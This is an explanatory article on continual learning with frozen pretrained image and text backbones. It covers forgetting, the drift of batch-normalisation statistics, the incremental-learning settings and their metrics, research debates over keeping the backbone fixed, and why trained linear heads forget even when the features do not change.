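# Continual learning on frozen pretrained backbones: what fixed features protect against and what they do not

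## Backbones, heads and streams

Continual learning is machine learning on streams, which are data that arrive over time and change in kind. A wildlife camera might photograph deer and foxes in its first month and wolves and lynxes in its second, and its owner wants one classifier that can tell all four animals apart. Neural networks do badly at this by default, because training on the wolves and lynxes tends to erase what they had learned about the deer and foxes. A common remedy is to take a network already trained on a large collection of images, keep it fixed, and train only a small classifier on its output. How well this works depends on what stays fixed, how the stream is composed, and how performance is measured.

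### Forgetting and plasticity

Most experiments use an artificial stream. The experimenter takes a labelled dataset, such as CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes of small photographs, splits it into, say, ten tasks of ten classes each, and trains the network on one task after another. During task 2, the learner has no access to the data from task 1, except for a few stored examples if the rules permit them. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce only the error on task 2. Accuracy on task 1 then falls quickly and by a large amount, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

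Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes from learning a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that they do not. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it can learn them when their data is mixed together.

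Loss of plasticity is a different failure from forgetting. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a network that gradually loses its ability to learn from new data over long training, whatever happens to its accuracy on old data. Either failure could occur without the other. For example, a network could retain its first ten tasks but barely learn the eleventh.

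Stability and plasticity conflict because the weights that must change for the new task are often the ones that must stay fixed for the old one. Stephen Grossberg described this tension, known as the stability-plasticity dilemma, in the early 1980s. Researchers have given plasticity less attention, and *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) says it is often an afterthought.

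Experimenters usually place a method between two reference points. The lower one is naive sequential training, with no protection against forgetting, and the upper one is joint training on all the data at once. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* that the gap between them reflects more than forgetting and lost plasticity. Joint training also lets the network learn from comparisons between old and new data, and some features that serve both may never emerge when the data come separately, even in a learner with perfect memory.

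### What stays fixed

A classifier network splits naturally in two:

$$f(x) = g(\varphi(x))$$

The backbone $\varphi$ is everything up to the last layer. It turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $z$, a list of numbers. The head $g$ turns that list into a label. In the simplest case the head is one linear layer, which Lesort, George and Rish (2022), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, write as $o = Az + b$. The matrix $A$ has one row per class, $b$ has one number per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score in $o$. (Other heads have several layers, or store statistics such as class averages and involve no gradient descent at all.)

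The head is much smaller than the backbone. The backbone of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional image network from 2015, has about 23.5 million parameters and outputs 2,048 features. A linear head for 100 classes has 100 × 2,048 weights and 100 offsets, or 204,900 parameters, which is under 1% of the network. Each additional class adds 2,049 parameters.

Much recent work instead uses ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them much as a language model processes a sequence of words. Its feature vector has 768 entries, the width used in *Miles* (2026), so the same 100-class head needs only 76,900 parameters, compared with about 86 million in the backbone.

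When the backbone is frozen, training changes only $A$ and $b$, so the same photograph of a fox produces the same 2,048 numbers at the end of the stream as at the beginning. Lesort and colleagues call changes in those numbers "projection drift", and a fixed backbone prevents it. Freezing the backbone also saves computation, because one can compute each feature vector once and store it.

Not all papers use "frozen" in this sense. *CLARE* (2026) keeps the pretrained weights of a ViT-B/16 fixed but inserts small trainable modules called adapters into every transformer block and trains them throughout the stream. *One Adapter, Many Tasks* (2026) has a similar design. In both, training the adapters can change the feature vector of an old photograph even though the original weights stay fixed, so the guarantee in the previous paragraph does not hold.

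A subtler leak occurs in ResNet-50 itself. It contains 53 batch-normalisation layers, each of which rescales the activations $a$ that pass through it:

$$a' = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are ordinary weights, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are not weights. In training mode the layer takes them from the current batch of images; in evaluation mode it uses running averages accumulated during training. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* stores these averages as buffers, separate from the trainable parameters, so switching off the gradients does nothing to stop them. They move whenever the layer runs in training mode, by default according to

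$$\mu \leftarrow 0.9\,\mu + 0.1\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

Suppose the wildlife camera switches from daytime to night-time pictures and the batch means settle at a new value. The running mean moves 65% of the way there after 10 batches and 90% after 22. A daytime picture of a fox is now normalized with night-time statistics, so its feature vector changes even though no weight has. *Continual Normalization* (Pham, Liu and Hoi, 2022) calls this the cross-task normalization effect, and *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (2021) notes that it can cause forgetting even when every parameter is frozen.

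Running the backbone in evaluation mode keeps batch normalisation's running averages fixed. In PyTorch, this is a separate step from freezing the weights. According to Keras' *BatchNormalization layer* documentation, marking a batch normalisation layer as untrainable also fixes its averages. A backbone counts as frozen only when both its weights and its statistics stay fixed. ViT-B/16 avoids the problem because it uses layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance from each input and keeps no running averages.

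### Three settings, and two ways to deliver the data

The same sequence of tasks can be much easier or harder depending on what the learner must predict at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) classifies the resulting problems by the function to be learned. Below, $\mathcal{X}$ denotes the inputs, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of tasks and $\mathcal{Y}$ the labels within a task.

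In task-incremental learning, the function is $\mathcal{X}\times\mathcal{C}\to\mathcal{Y}$, so the learner is given the task along with the picture at test time. If task 1 was cats and dogs and task 2 was cows and horses, the learner only has to decide between cat and dog, or between cow and horse. Each task can have its own head. On a frozen backbone, training one head changes nothing that the others use, so forgetting is impossible. Galashov, Mitrovic and colleagues (2023), in *Continually Learning Representations at Scale*, remark that this no longer amounts to a continual-learning problem. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, also point out that if a task contains a single class, the task label alone reveals the answer.

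In class-incremental learning, the learner does not receive the task label. The function becomes $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{C}\times\mathcal{Y}$, and the learner must choose among all four animals, including between cat and cow, which never appeared in the same task. One can think of this as two problems: telling classes apart within a task and identifying the task the picture came from. The second tends to be harder. All classes share one head, which keeps training as classes arrive, so a frozen backbone no longer rules out forgetting.

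In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same but the inputs change. For example, a learner might classify cats and dogs in photographs, then in paintings. It learns a function $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{Y}$. The learner is not told the domain at test time, but it does not need to identify it because the possible labels are the same in every domain.

Experiments also differ in how much data the learner holds at once. In the usual batch setup, it gets a task's whole training set and may shuffle it and go over it repeatedly. *Miles*, for instance, trains for 20 passes per task in batches of 128 images. "Online" learning generally means using each example only once. "Streaming" learning also presents examples one at a time. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Elsayed and Mahmood, 2024) uses a strict version in which the learner predicts,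 receives the correct answer, updates, and cannot keep the example. The learner also gets no signal that one task has ended and another begun. Some streams have no sharp boundaries, only a gradual change in how often each kind of example appears. Usage of these terms varies between papers, and any of the three settings can be combined with any of these ways of delivering the data.

### Final accuracy and forgetting

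Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on the test set of task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $k$. Following Chaudhry and colleagues, the final average accuracy after $T$ tasks is

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

and forgetting is the average drop from each earlier task's best past score:

$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{j\le l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}\Big)$$

The last task is missing from the second sum because nothing has come after it. Here is an invented table for three tasks, in per cent:

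| After training on | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 84 | 90 | – |
| Task 3 | 69 | 78 | 93 |

The final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (69 + 78 + 93) / 3 = 80. Task 1 peaked at 84 and ended at 69, a drop of 15 points, and task 2 fell from 90 to 78, a drop of 12, so average forgetting is 13.5 points.

Many papers instead report backward transfer, which compares the final score on a task with the score immediately after learning it. Task 1 then starts from 80, so the drops are 11 and 12 and backward transfer is −11.5. This measure leaves out the brief improvement on task 1 from learning task 2. The formula in Galashov and colleagues also divides by all $T$ tasks, which would give 7.7 points here, though most of the figures in their tables fit a division by $T-1$. Forgetting scores from different papers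 can be compared only after checking how each paper defines them.

Neither number is enough by itself. A learner that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average accuracy as one that scores 100% and then 0%, and the two have opposite faults. Forgetting alone is easy to minimise: learn nothing after the first task. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore add a measure of intransigence, $I_k = a_k^* - a_{k,k}$, where $a_k^*$ is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference model trained jointly on tasks 1 to $k$. If that reference reached 95% on task 3 in the table, intransigence there would be 2 points. (Elsayed and Mahmood measure plasticity on single examples instead, by the share of the error that one update removes.)

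The forgetting score has another flaw in the class-incremental setting because it counts the effect of added classes as forgetting. After task 1 the learner chooses among ten classes, and after task 10 among a hundred. Accuracy on the first ten would fall somewhat even if the learner had forgotten nothing, because there are more wrong answers available. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) gives this as its reason for relying mainly on average accuracy.

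Measured forgetting also depends on which part of the network is tested. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the score of the head trained on the stream from that of a linear probe, a new linear layer trained on the backbone's features at test time. If the head's score drops a lot but the probe's drops little, the information is still in the features and the head no longer uses it correctly. A fully frozen backbone's features cannot degrade, so any forgetting must come from the head. Kim and colleagues also point out that features that never change have no plasticity.

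### Accuracy on what comes next

Work on online and streaming learning often uses a different score, online accuracy. At each step the learner predicts the label of the next example before training on it, and online accuracy is the running proportion of correct predictions. It measures how well the learner predicted examples as they arrived, whereas $A_T$ measures how well the final model does on everything the stream contained.

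A classifier can have near-perfect online accuracy and still do no better than chance on a balanced test set. Take a stream of ten classes with 1,000 pictures each, sorted by class. A rule that ignores the pictures and repeats the last label it received makes ten mistakes, one at the start of each class, for an online accuracy of 99.9%. At the end of the stream it assigns every picture to the tenth class, so it gets 10% on a balanced test set. Real streams are less neatly sorted, but photographs uploaded one after another often show the same thing. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) use a "blind classifier" of this kind to check how much of an online score could come from repeated labels alone. They propose replacing online accuracy with near-future accuracy, which is measured on examples just far enough ahead in the stream that recent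 labels no longer help.

Online accuracy is still useful when old data no longer matters, as with a robot that has to cope with today's lighting and may not need to classify last month's pictures. For Elsayed and Mahmood, forgetting in such a case matters mainly because the model must relearn useful features when a later task needs them, and online accuracy can reflect that relearning. A system that must recognise every species in an archive needs to be judged by its final score. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) reports both measures for the same stream, testing rapid adaptation during training and retention on a separate test set afterwards.

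## Three views on keeping the backbone fixed

Researchers broadly agree that a simple head on a frozen pretrained backbone scores well on the usual benchmarks. They disagree about why, and about what to do next. Some see the scores as a reason to keep the backbone fixed. Others think the scores mostly reflect what the network learned before the stream began, and want to study how a network can learn features from the stream itself. A third group takes a middle position and allows a small change to the backbone, usually on the first batch of data.

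### Leave the backbone alone

Forgetting comes from updating parameters, so in *RanPAC*, McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023) look for ways to learn without updating any. The learner can still take in new classes by accumulating statistics.

Hayes and Kanan (2019), in *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis*, gave an early demonstration of continual learning on a frozen backbone. Their head, streaming LDA, stores the average feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary together. A new picture of a wolf changes the wolf average and leaves the fox average unchanged. This independence, they write, "directly avoids the stability-plasticity dilemma". The shared matrix changes as classes arrive, but they expect this to cause at most gradual forgetting. They justify fixing the backbone by noting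 that the filters in a network's early layers differ little between large collections of natural photographs. They also freeze the late layers, which this argument supports less well.

The method is also fast and needs little memory. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, it took 30 minutes. iCaRL, an older method that updates the whole network and stores 20 pictures per class, took 62 hours on the same hardware. iCaRL's stored pictures fill about 3 gigabytes, while this method's covariance matrix fills about one megabyte. Whatever its other merits, this is a strong practical argument for using the method on a robot with little memory or where privacy rules forbid keeping the data.

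A head can also fail without forgetting anything. Momeni, Mazumder and Liu, in *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models*, discuss a problem called inter-task class separation: a learner that never sees foxes and wolves together has trouble learning the boundary between them. Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, write the probability that a picture $x$ shows class $y$ of task $t$ as a product:

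$$P(y\mid x) = P(y\mid x,t)\,P(t\mid x)$$

Suppose the learner sees a picture of a fox. It is 98% sure of "fox" if the picture comes from the first month (deer and foxes), and 99% sure of "wolf" if it comes from the second (wolves and lynxes). If it cannot tell which month the picture comes from and gives each 50%, then "fox" gets 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.490 and "wolf" gets 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. The learner answers "wolf", although it separates the animals within each month almost perfectly.

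Stored statistics help here too. Because all classes share one fixed feature space, the learner can compare a fox average with a wolf average even if no training batch contained both animals. KLDA, the method of Momeni and colleagues, in effect treats every class as its own task, so the first factor is always 1 and the learner only has to judge how well the picture fits each class's stored distribution. Accuracy then depends entirely on how well the features separate classes such as foxes and wolves, and the three researchers acknowledge that it may suffer in a domain that the pretrained model does not suit.

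With BART-base, a pretrained language model, an ensemble of five KLDA heads still beat joint fine-tuning of the whole network on three of four text datasets and nearly matched it on the fourth. With image backbones, a single KLDA head scored about three points below joint training on the 200-class TinyImageNet.

Momeni and Liu go further and argue that a continual learner need not learn new features. If the features change after the old data has gone, the learner cannot fully update the old classes, and a few replayed examples are too small a sample to repair the damage. A learner could give each task its own protected features, but the same animal would then have a different representation for each task. They also compare the learner to an adult who, when learning a new breed of dog, relies on familiar features such as fur texture and ear shape and mainly attaches a new name to them.

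The neuroscience they cite supports this only loosely. It describes representations in early visual areas that may drift while later circuits maintain a stable reading, whereas the representations in a frozen network do not drift. If a model's features fall short, Momeni and Liu suggest fine-tuning the model with self-supervised learning (training that needs no labels) on a large body of data from the domain before the stream begins.

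### Learn the features from the stream

Galashov and colleagues at DeepMind accept the scores but disagree about how to interpret them. Experimenters make many streams by splitting CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and many public backbones were pretrained on ImageNet. On most of these streams, pretrained features with simple training beat the best published continual-learning methods, and tuning the backbone adds little. They interpret this small gain as a sign that the pretraining data and the stream overlap. A stream that a learner can master without learning any features cannot measure how well a method learns them.

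The same small gap would appear if the features really were general, so these benchmarks cannot settle the question. Momeni and colleagues partly address this objection. They criticise earlier work for using backbones whose labelled pretraining data already covered the classes in the stream, and for images they use DINOv2, a model trained without labels. This removes the leaked labels but does not make the pretraining images different in kind from the test images. Galashov and colleagues also tested self-supervised backbones, and their objection applies to those too.

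Galashov and colleagues also expect new things to keep appearing that no pretraining covered. For example, a language model trained before 2020 may be unable to write meaningfully about COVID. They contrast their position with that of Oleksiy Ostapenko and colleagues, who would freeze a sufficiently general representation and learn only the output layer. Galashov and colleagues reply that such a representation "might not exist".

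They would therefore move continual learning into pretraining. The network trains on large datasets one after another, such as the animals in ImageNet and then its man-made objects. After each dataset, researchers fine-tune separate copies of the network on smaller tasks to test whether its features still work for all the data seen so far. Fine-tuning these copies does not change the backbone itself.

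Bayle, Mermillod and French (2025) take the objection further in *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* A backbone extracts the features that helped with its pretraining task and ignores others, so anyone who freezes it assumes that the same features will separate all future classes. Many methods claim to work without knowing when the task will change. They ask for methods that also make no assumption about what the future tasks could be. They built a counterexample from artificial images whose classes a network can learn from raw pixels but not from the features of a frozen ResNet-18. Such images are unlikely in practice, but they show that a backbone can discard the information a later task needs.

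Bayle and colleagues do not think that continually training the backbone solves this. A network can separate white horses from white unicorns by detecting only the horn, so training need not teach it about legs or manes, which a later class may require. Their method therefore stores compressed pictures and trains a new network on them at test time. This makes weaker assumptions about future data but requires storing data from the whole stream, which Hayes and Kanan set out to avoid. Bayle and colleagues admit that every method makes some assumptions, since even the choice of an architecture is one.

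Elsayed and Mahmood challenge the claim that changing the features must cause forgetting. Their training rule, UPGD, estimates how much setting each weight to zero would raise the error. It protects the weights that matter most and adds noise to the others, which keeps them easy to change. In their tests on streams whose inputs or labels change hundreds of times, many existing methods either forgot useful features or lost plasticity, while UPGD was among the few that avoided both. This does not directly refute Momeni and Liu, because Elsayed and Mahmood judged learners mainly by online accuracy, and Momeni and Liu by final accuracy.

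### Change it a little, early or slowly

The backbone can be trained at some stages and kept fixed at others. In *First Session Adaptation*, Panos, Kobe and colleagues (2023) ask when changing it is worth the risk. A network trained on web photographs may meet very different images when the stream starts, and adapting to them can help a lot. Later batches bring new classes, but usually from the same source, so the ideal features change less. Their example is a household robot, for which new objects in the same home are a milder change than a move to a different home.

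Training the backbone only on the first batch also limits the harm, because there are no earlier classes to forget and the head has no stored statistics that changes to the backbone could make outdated. Panos and colleagues train the backbone with a temporary linear head, discard that head, freeze the backbone, and accumulate LDA statistics from then on, so the rest of the stream has the full protection of fixed features. They either adjust the whole backbone or, when images are scarce, train only FiLM layers, which multiply each channel of the activations by one learned number and add another.

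This beat earlier methods in 15 of the 16 settings they tried. They conclude that current approaches to adapting the backbone throughout the stream "are not working as expected". That conclusion applies to the methods of 2023, and better ones might still work.

Early adaptation is also risky, because a backbone adjusted to the first ten classes may lose features that the next ninety need. *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework that partly guards against this by building the classifier on the combined feature vectors of the original network and an adapted copy. This keeps the original's general features while adding ones that fit the new domain better.

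RanPAC's main idea is a fixed random layer between the backbone and the head, but it also has an optional first phase that trains a few added parameters on the first batch. McDonnell and colleagues report that the random layer is particularly useful when combined with this training. They caution that learning to adapt on the first task "requires additional assumptions and architectural choices". The main assumption is that later batches resemble the first. Panos and colleagues largely make this assumption, since in most of their experiments every batch comes from the same dataset.

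Another option is to train the backbone slowly. SLCA, which McDonnell and colleagues describe, fine-tunes the backbone at a lower learning rate than the head. Such a learner can adapt to a stream that keeps changing, but its feature vectors are no longer guaranteed to stay fixed, and any stored statistics slowly go out of date.

### Authors who hold more than one view

Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, put a class-mean classifier on a frozen ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, it reached 83.70% accuracy, close to the 83.83% of L2P, a more elaborate method that learns extra input vectors, called prompts, for the same network. They consider pretrained weights a reasonable starting point but call for methods that "continually add quality to the learning representations" and for benchmarks that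 differ more from the pretraining data.

Hayes and Kanan freeze the backbone in their method, but they acknowledge that training the hidden layers could achieve more. They urge other researchers to try training only the output layer first, to check that any more complicated method is worth the added complexity. They trained a ResNet-18 backbone on 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes before freezing it, which comes close to first-session adaptation. When only the last layer was then trained, with the full dataset available at once, the network reached 85% of the fully trained network's score on ImageNet.

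Some researchers who want to learn features from the stream also use or accept frozen backbones. Elsayed and Mahmood write that methods that need pretraining do not fit streaming learning, but in one experiment they train a two-layer head on a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50. Galashov and colleagues accept that a frozen backbone could be a valid choice for a specific practical task. In their CIFAR-100 tests, a backbone with updates scaled down tenfold ended slightly ahead of a frozen one.

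Much of the dispute is therefore about which data streams matter. Someone who classifies ordinary photographs and someone who wants a system that can learn anything may disagree about freezing the backbone and both be right about their own case.

### Five questions

The views part on five questions that experiments can address:

1. Does the head forget? McDonnell and colleagues warn that a linear head trained by gradient descent can, and they accumulate class statistics for that reason.

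2. Does the head stay able to learn? A class average has no trained weights that could become hard to change, but a head with several trained layers does. Elsayed and Mahmood expected such a head to lose plasticity even on fixed ResNet-50 features. Galashov and colleagues saw no such loss in continued pretraining and doubt that it needs attention soon.

3. Does the approach hold with many classes? The feature vector keeps its length as classes multiply, so more and more of them have to share the same space. Momeni and colleagues tested at most 200 classes, and Hayes and Kanan went up to 1,000.

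4. Whose accuracy is being measured? A high final score may owe more to the pretraining than to anything the learner did during the stream. Momeni and Liu can accept this, because good pretrained features are what they set out to exploit. For Galashov and colleagues it makes the benchmark useless for studying how features develop.

5. What happens far from the pretraining data? Momeni and Liu would adapt the backbone before the stream starts, Panos and colleagues on its first batch, and Galashov and colleagues for as long as new data arrives. Bayle and colleagues would do without a pretrained backbone.

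## Why a trained head forgets even when the features do not change

Freezing the backbone keeps an image's feature vector the same, but the predicted label can still change because gradient descent updates the head with every batch. On one common benchmark, a head trained this way finished below 18% accuracy, while a class-mean classifier reached almost 84% on the same features.

### Three causes

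With $w_k$ for the weights of class $k$ and $b_k$ for its offset, a linear head's score for that class is

$$o_k = w_k\cdot z + b_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_k + b_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the weight vector and the feature vector. The highest score wins, so a class can win because its vector points the right way or simply because its vector is long. Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual Learning in Deep Networks*, name three ways in which such a head can fail on a stream.

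Training on new classes can change the weight vectors of old ones. If the fox vector turns or shrinks during a month of training on wolf pictures, its score on fox pictures falls.

Similar classes can also interfere with each other. Foxes and wolves have similar feature vectors, so the weight vectors that suit them are similar too. If the head is trained on wolves only after the fox pictures are gone, the new wolf weight vector cannot be checked against those pictures and may score too high on foxes. The head may then label foxes as wolves even though the fox weight vector has not changed.

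The last cause is projection drift. Freezing the backbone removes it and leaves the other two causes in place.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept such as "yellow" as a direction in a layer's activations, which later layers read with their own vectors. Training can make the concept harder to recover by rotating its direction towards other concepts or shrinking it. Training can also move the direction without crowding it, so that the later layers' reading vectors no longer line up with it. Realigning those vectors undoes the damage. A frozen backbone prevents both kinds of damage, but training a head on top of it moves the reading vectors while the directions stay fixed, which causes the same misalignment. Retraining the head can repair this, provided that some data from the old classes remains.

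### What one gradient step does

The usual training loss is cross-entropy. The head turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class $y$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y = -o_y + \log\sum_j e^{o_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to one score gives $p_k - 1[k=y]$, where the bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Since $o_k = w_k\cdot z + b_k$, the chain rule multiplies this by $z$:

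$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - 1[k=y])\,z$$

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times this gradient. This adds $\eta(1-p_y)z$ to the correct class's vector and subtracts $\eta p_k z$ from the vector of every other class $k$. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the amount added to the correct class's vector equals the total subtracted from the others.

With shuffled data these pushes balance, because a fox picture soon follows and pushes the other way. During a run of wolf pictures $z_1, \dots, z_n$ no fox picture follows. The fox class's score on an old fox picture $z_A$ then changes by

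$$-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_A^{(t)}\,(z_t\cdot z_A)$$

where $p_A^{(t)}$ is the probability the head gives to "fox" on the $t$-th wolf picture. The wolf class's score on the same fox picture rises by a similar sum, with $1-p_C^{(t)}$ in place of $p_A^{(t)}$. The more the two animals resemble each other in feature space, the larger the product $z_t\cdot z_A$ and the greater the damage. In ResNet-50 the products cannot even be negative, because each feature is an average of activations that are zero or more. No wolf picture can raise the fox score on a fox.

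Here is a small example with two features and no offsets. Pictures of the old class A (foxes) are at $z=(1,0)$, and pictures of the new class C (wolves) are at $z=(0.8,0.6)$. After training on A, $w_A=(2,0)$, and C starts at $w_C=(0,0)$. The head is then trained for two steps on C alone, with a step size of 1.

| | $w_A$ | $w_C$ | Scores on a picture of A (A, C) | Scores on a picture of C (A, C) |
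|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 2.000, 0.000 | 1.600, 0.000 |
| After step 1 | (1.334, −0.499) | (0.666, 0.499) | 1.334, 0.666 | 0.768, 0.832 |
| After step 2 | (0.947, −0.790) | (1.053, 0.790) | 0.947, 1.053 | 0.284, 1.316 |

Initially, the head gives the new picture an 83% probability of being A, so the first step subtracts 0.832 × (0.8, 0.6) from $w_A$ and adds the same amount to $w_C$. The probability of A on that picture is then 48%, and the second step moves the vectors again, by 0.484 × (0.8, 0.6). On a picture of A, the head now scores 0.947 for A and 1.053 for C, so it misclassifies the picture even though the feature vector of A has not changed.

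After the first step the head classified both animals correctly, so a good boundary exists in these features and training had found it. But the head gave C only a 52% probability on its own picture, and a higher probability would still lower the cross-entropy loss, so the weights kept changing. The second step made the head more confident on C but worse on A.

### How much accuracy a trained head loses

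The class-mean classifier of Janson and colleagues reached 83.70% accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. On the same frozen ViT-B/16, a head trained by gradient descent ended at 17.72%, with a forgetting score of 59.09 points. The features can support at least 83.70% accuracy, so the 66-point shortfall comes from the trained head.

The trained head's accuracy of 17.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.34 points, first appeared in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*. That is not far above the 10% a head would score if it labelled the last task's ten classes perfectly and got the first nine tasks entirely wrong. The head had learned those nine tasks earlier. If the forgetting score follows the usual formula, the head's best accuracy on each averaged about 71%.

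Training the whole ViT in sequence gave a final average of 33.61%, better than training only the head. This comparison needs some caution because the table gives the fully trained network a forgetting score of 86.87, while that average allows at most about 74 under the usual formula. Still, freezing a backbone and training a head in the ordinary way does not necessarily reduce forgetting.

Galashov and colleagues ran a similar class-incremental test, also on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with a linear head on frozen ResNet-50 backbones. They pretrained all the backbones on ImageNet, one with supervised training and the others with BYOL, ReLICv2 and SemPPL, which they class as self-supervised. All figures are in per cent.

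| Backbone | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Final accuracy with replay | Forgetting with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 43.04 | 11.9 | 59.54 | 0.2 |
| BYOL | 39.85 | 24.8 | 62.69 | 1.2 |
| ReLICv2 | 46.88 | 24.04 | 69.56 | 3.92 |
| SemPPL | 51.02 | 17.45 | 69.56 | 4.22 |

BYOL's reported 1.2 does not fit its other scores in the paper, which imply about 4. The supervised backbone forgot the least, partly because its head had learned the tasks less well in the first place. It averaged 53.69% on each task just after learning it, compared with 68.47% for ReLICv2.

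After each step on 1,024 new pictures, the head took one step on a separate batch with two pictures from each earlier task, which makes 18 pictures during the tenth task. If the loss averages over its batch, as is usual, those 18 pictures together get as much weight as the 1,024 new ones. The test shows that replaying a few old pictures after each step prevents most of the forgetting. It doesn't show how small a store of old pictures would be enough, because the description sets no limit on how many the learner may keep.

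Even without replay, these heads kept far more than the 17.72% on the ViT. One possible reason, based on the update formula, is that the damage from a run of new pictures grows with the step size and the number of steps. Galashov and colleagues tried five learning rates, from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The backbones and image sizes also differ, so comparing the two papers does not isolate the cause. The 17.72% comes from a single training recipe, and one with smaller or fewer steps could have scored higher.

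The head also forgets more than the features when the backbone is trained. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, trained whole networks on streams and compared each network's own head with a linear probe. A small replay store kept the features of old classes separable, but the head needed a much larger store to classify those classes well. The gap between head and probe closed only when the store held nearly all the old data. In networks that started from pretrained weights, the probe's accuracy on old tasks hardly fell even with very little replay, so freezing these backbones protects features that would have degraded little anyway.

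### Why separate heads forget nothing

When each task has its own head, it also has its own softmax, so the probabilities in task 2 cover only wolves and lynxes. The fox vector does not appear in the loss, so its gradient is zero. The frozen backbone keeps everything else fixed, so this design guarantees zero forgetting. Galashov and colleagues report 79.48% final accuracy and 0% forgetting for separate heads on the frozen ReLICv2 backbone, with CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

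The same setting isolates drift, because separate heads remove both changes to the head's weights and interference between tasks. When Galashov and colleagues trained the ReLICv2 backbone along with the heads, forgetting rose to 13.73%, but it was 2.96% when they made the backbone's updates ten times smaller.

A single head on the frozen ReLICv2 backbone scored 46.88% without replay and 69.56% with it, while separate heads scored 79.48%. The remaining gap of about ten points is mostly due to the single head having to choose among 100 classes instead of ten, which replay cannot change.

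Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, make the difference between the settings precise. They start from the product met earlier, in which the probability of a class is its probability within the task times the probability of the task. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log P(y\mid x) = -\log P(y\mid x,t) - \log P(t\mid x)$$

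If the learner recognises the fox with 98% confidence within its month but gives the correct month a probability of only 50%, the loss is 0.02 from the animal and 0.69 from the month. Telling the learner the month removes the 0.69. Kim and colleagues also prove that a class-incremental learner with a low loss must be good at both parts, so no method can avoid identifying the task.

Training a separate head for each task and taking the highest score across all of them does not solve the problem, because training on one task at a time does not put the heads' scores on a common scale. Adding 10 to every score in one head leaves its probabilities, and therefore its training loss, unchanged, but at test time that head would have the highest score on almost every picture.

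### Normalising the class vectors

Some remedies change the head so that new classes cannot score higher merely because their weight vectors are longer. After training on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each, Lesort and colleagues found that the last two classes had clearly longer weight vectors and larger offsets than the other eight.

They compared several versions of the linear head on frozen backbones. One drops the offset. Another, WeightNorm, also fixes every weight vector at length 1, so the score is $\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_k$. CosLayer uses only $\cos\theta_k$. Given the same weight vectors, WeightNorm and CosLayer always predict the same class, because $\lVert z\rVert$ is the same for every class. The two differ in training, where WeightNorm gives pictures with long feature vectors more influence.

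In the fox example, the unit vectors pointing at each class's own pictures would be $w_A=(1,0)$ and $w_C=(0.8,0.6)$. A picture of A then scores 1 for A and 0.8 for C, and a picture of C scores the reverse. Extra training on C cannot make C outscore A on pictures of A by lengthening $w_C$. It can still turn $w_A$ away from those pictures, so normalising reduces forgetting but does not rule it out.

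Lesort and colleagues tested the heads on CIFAR-10 and on CORe50, which contains 50 household objects filmed against different backgrounds. They trained with ordinary gradient descent for five passes per task and repeated each stream in eight task orders. As new classes arrived, the ordinary linear head failed, while WeightNorm and CosLayer kept learning. An older form of weight normalisation did poorly. It also learns a scale and an offset, and the learned scale lets the weight vectors differ in length again.

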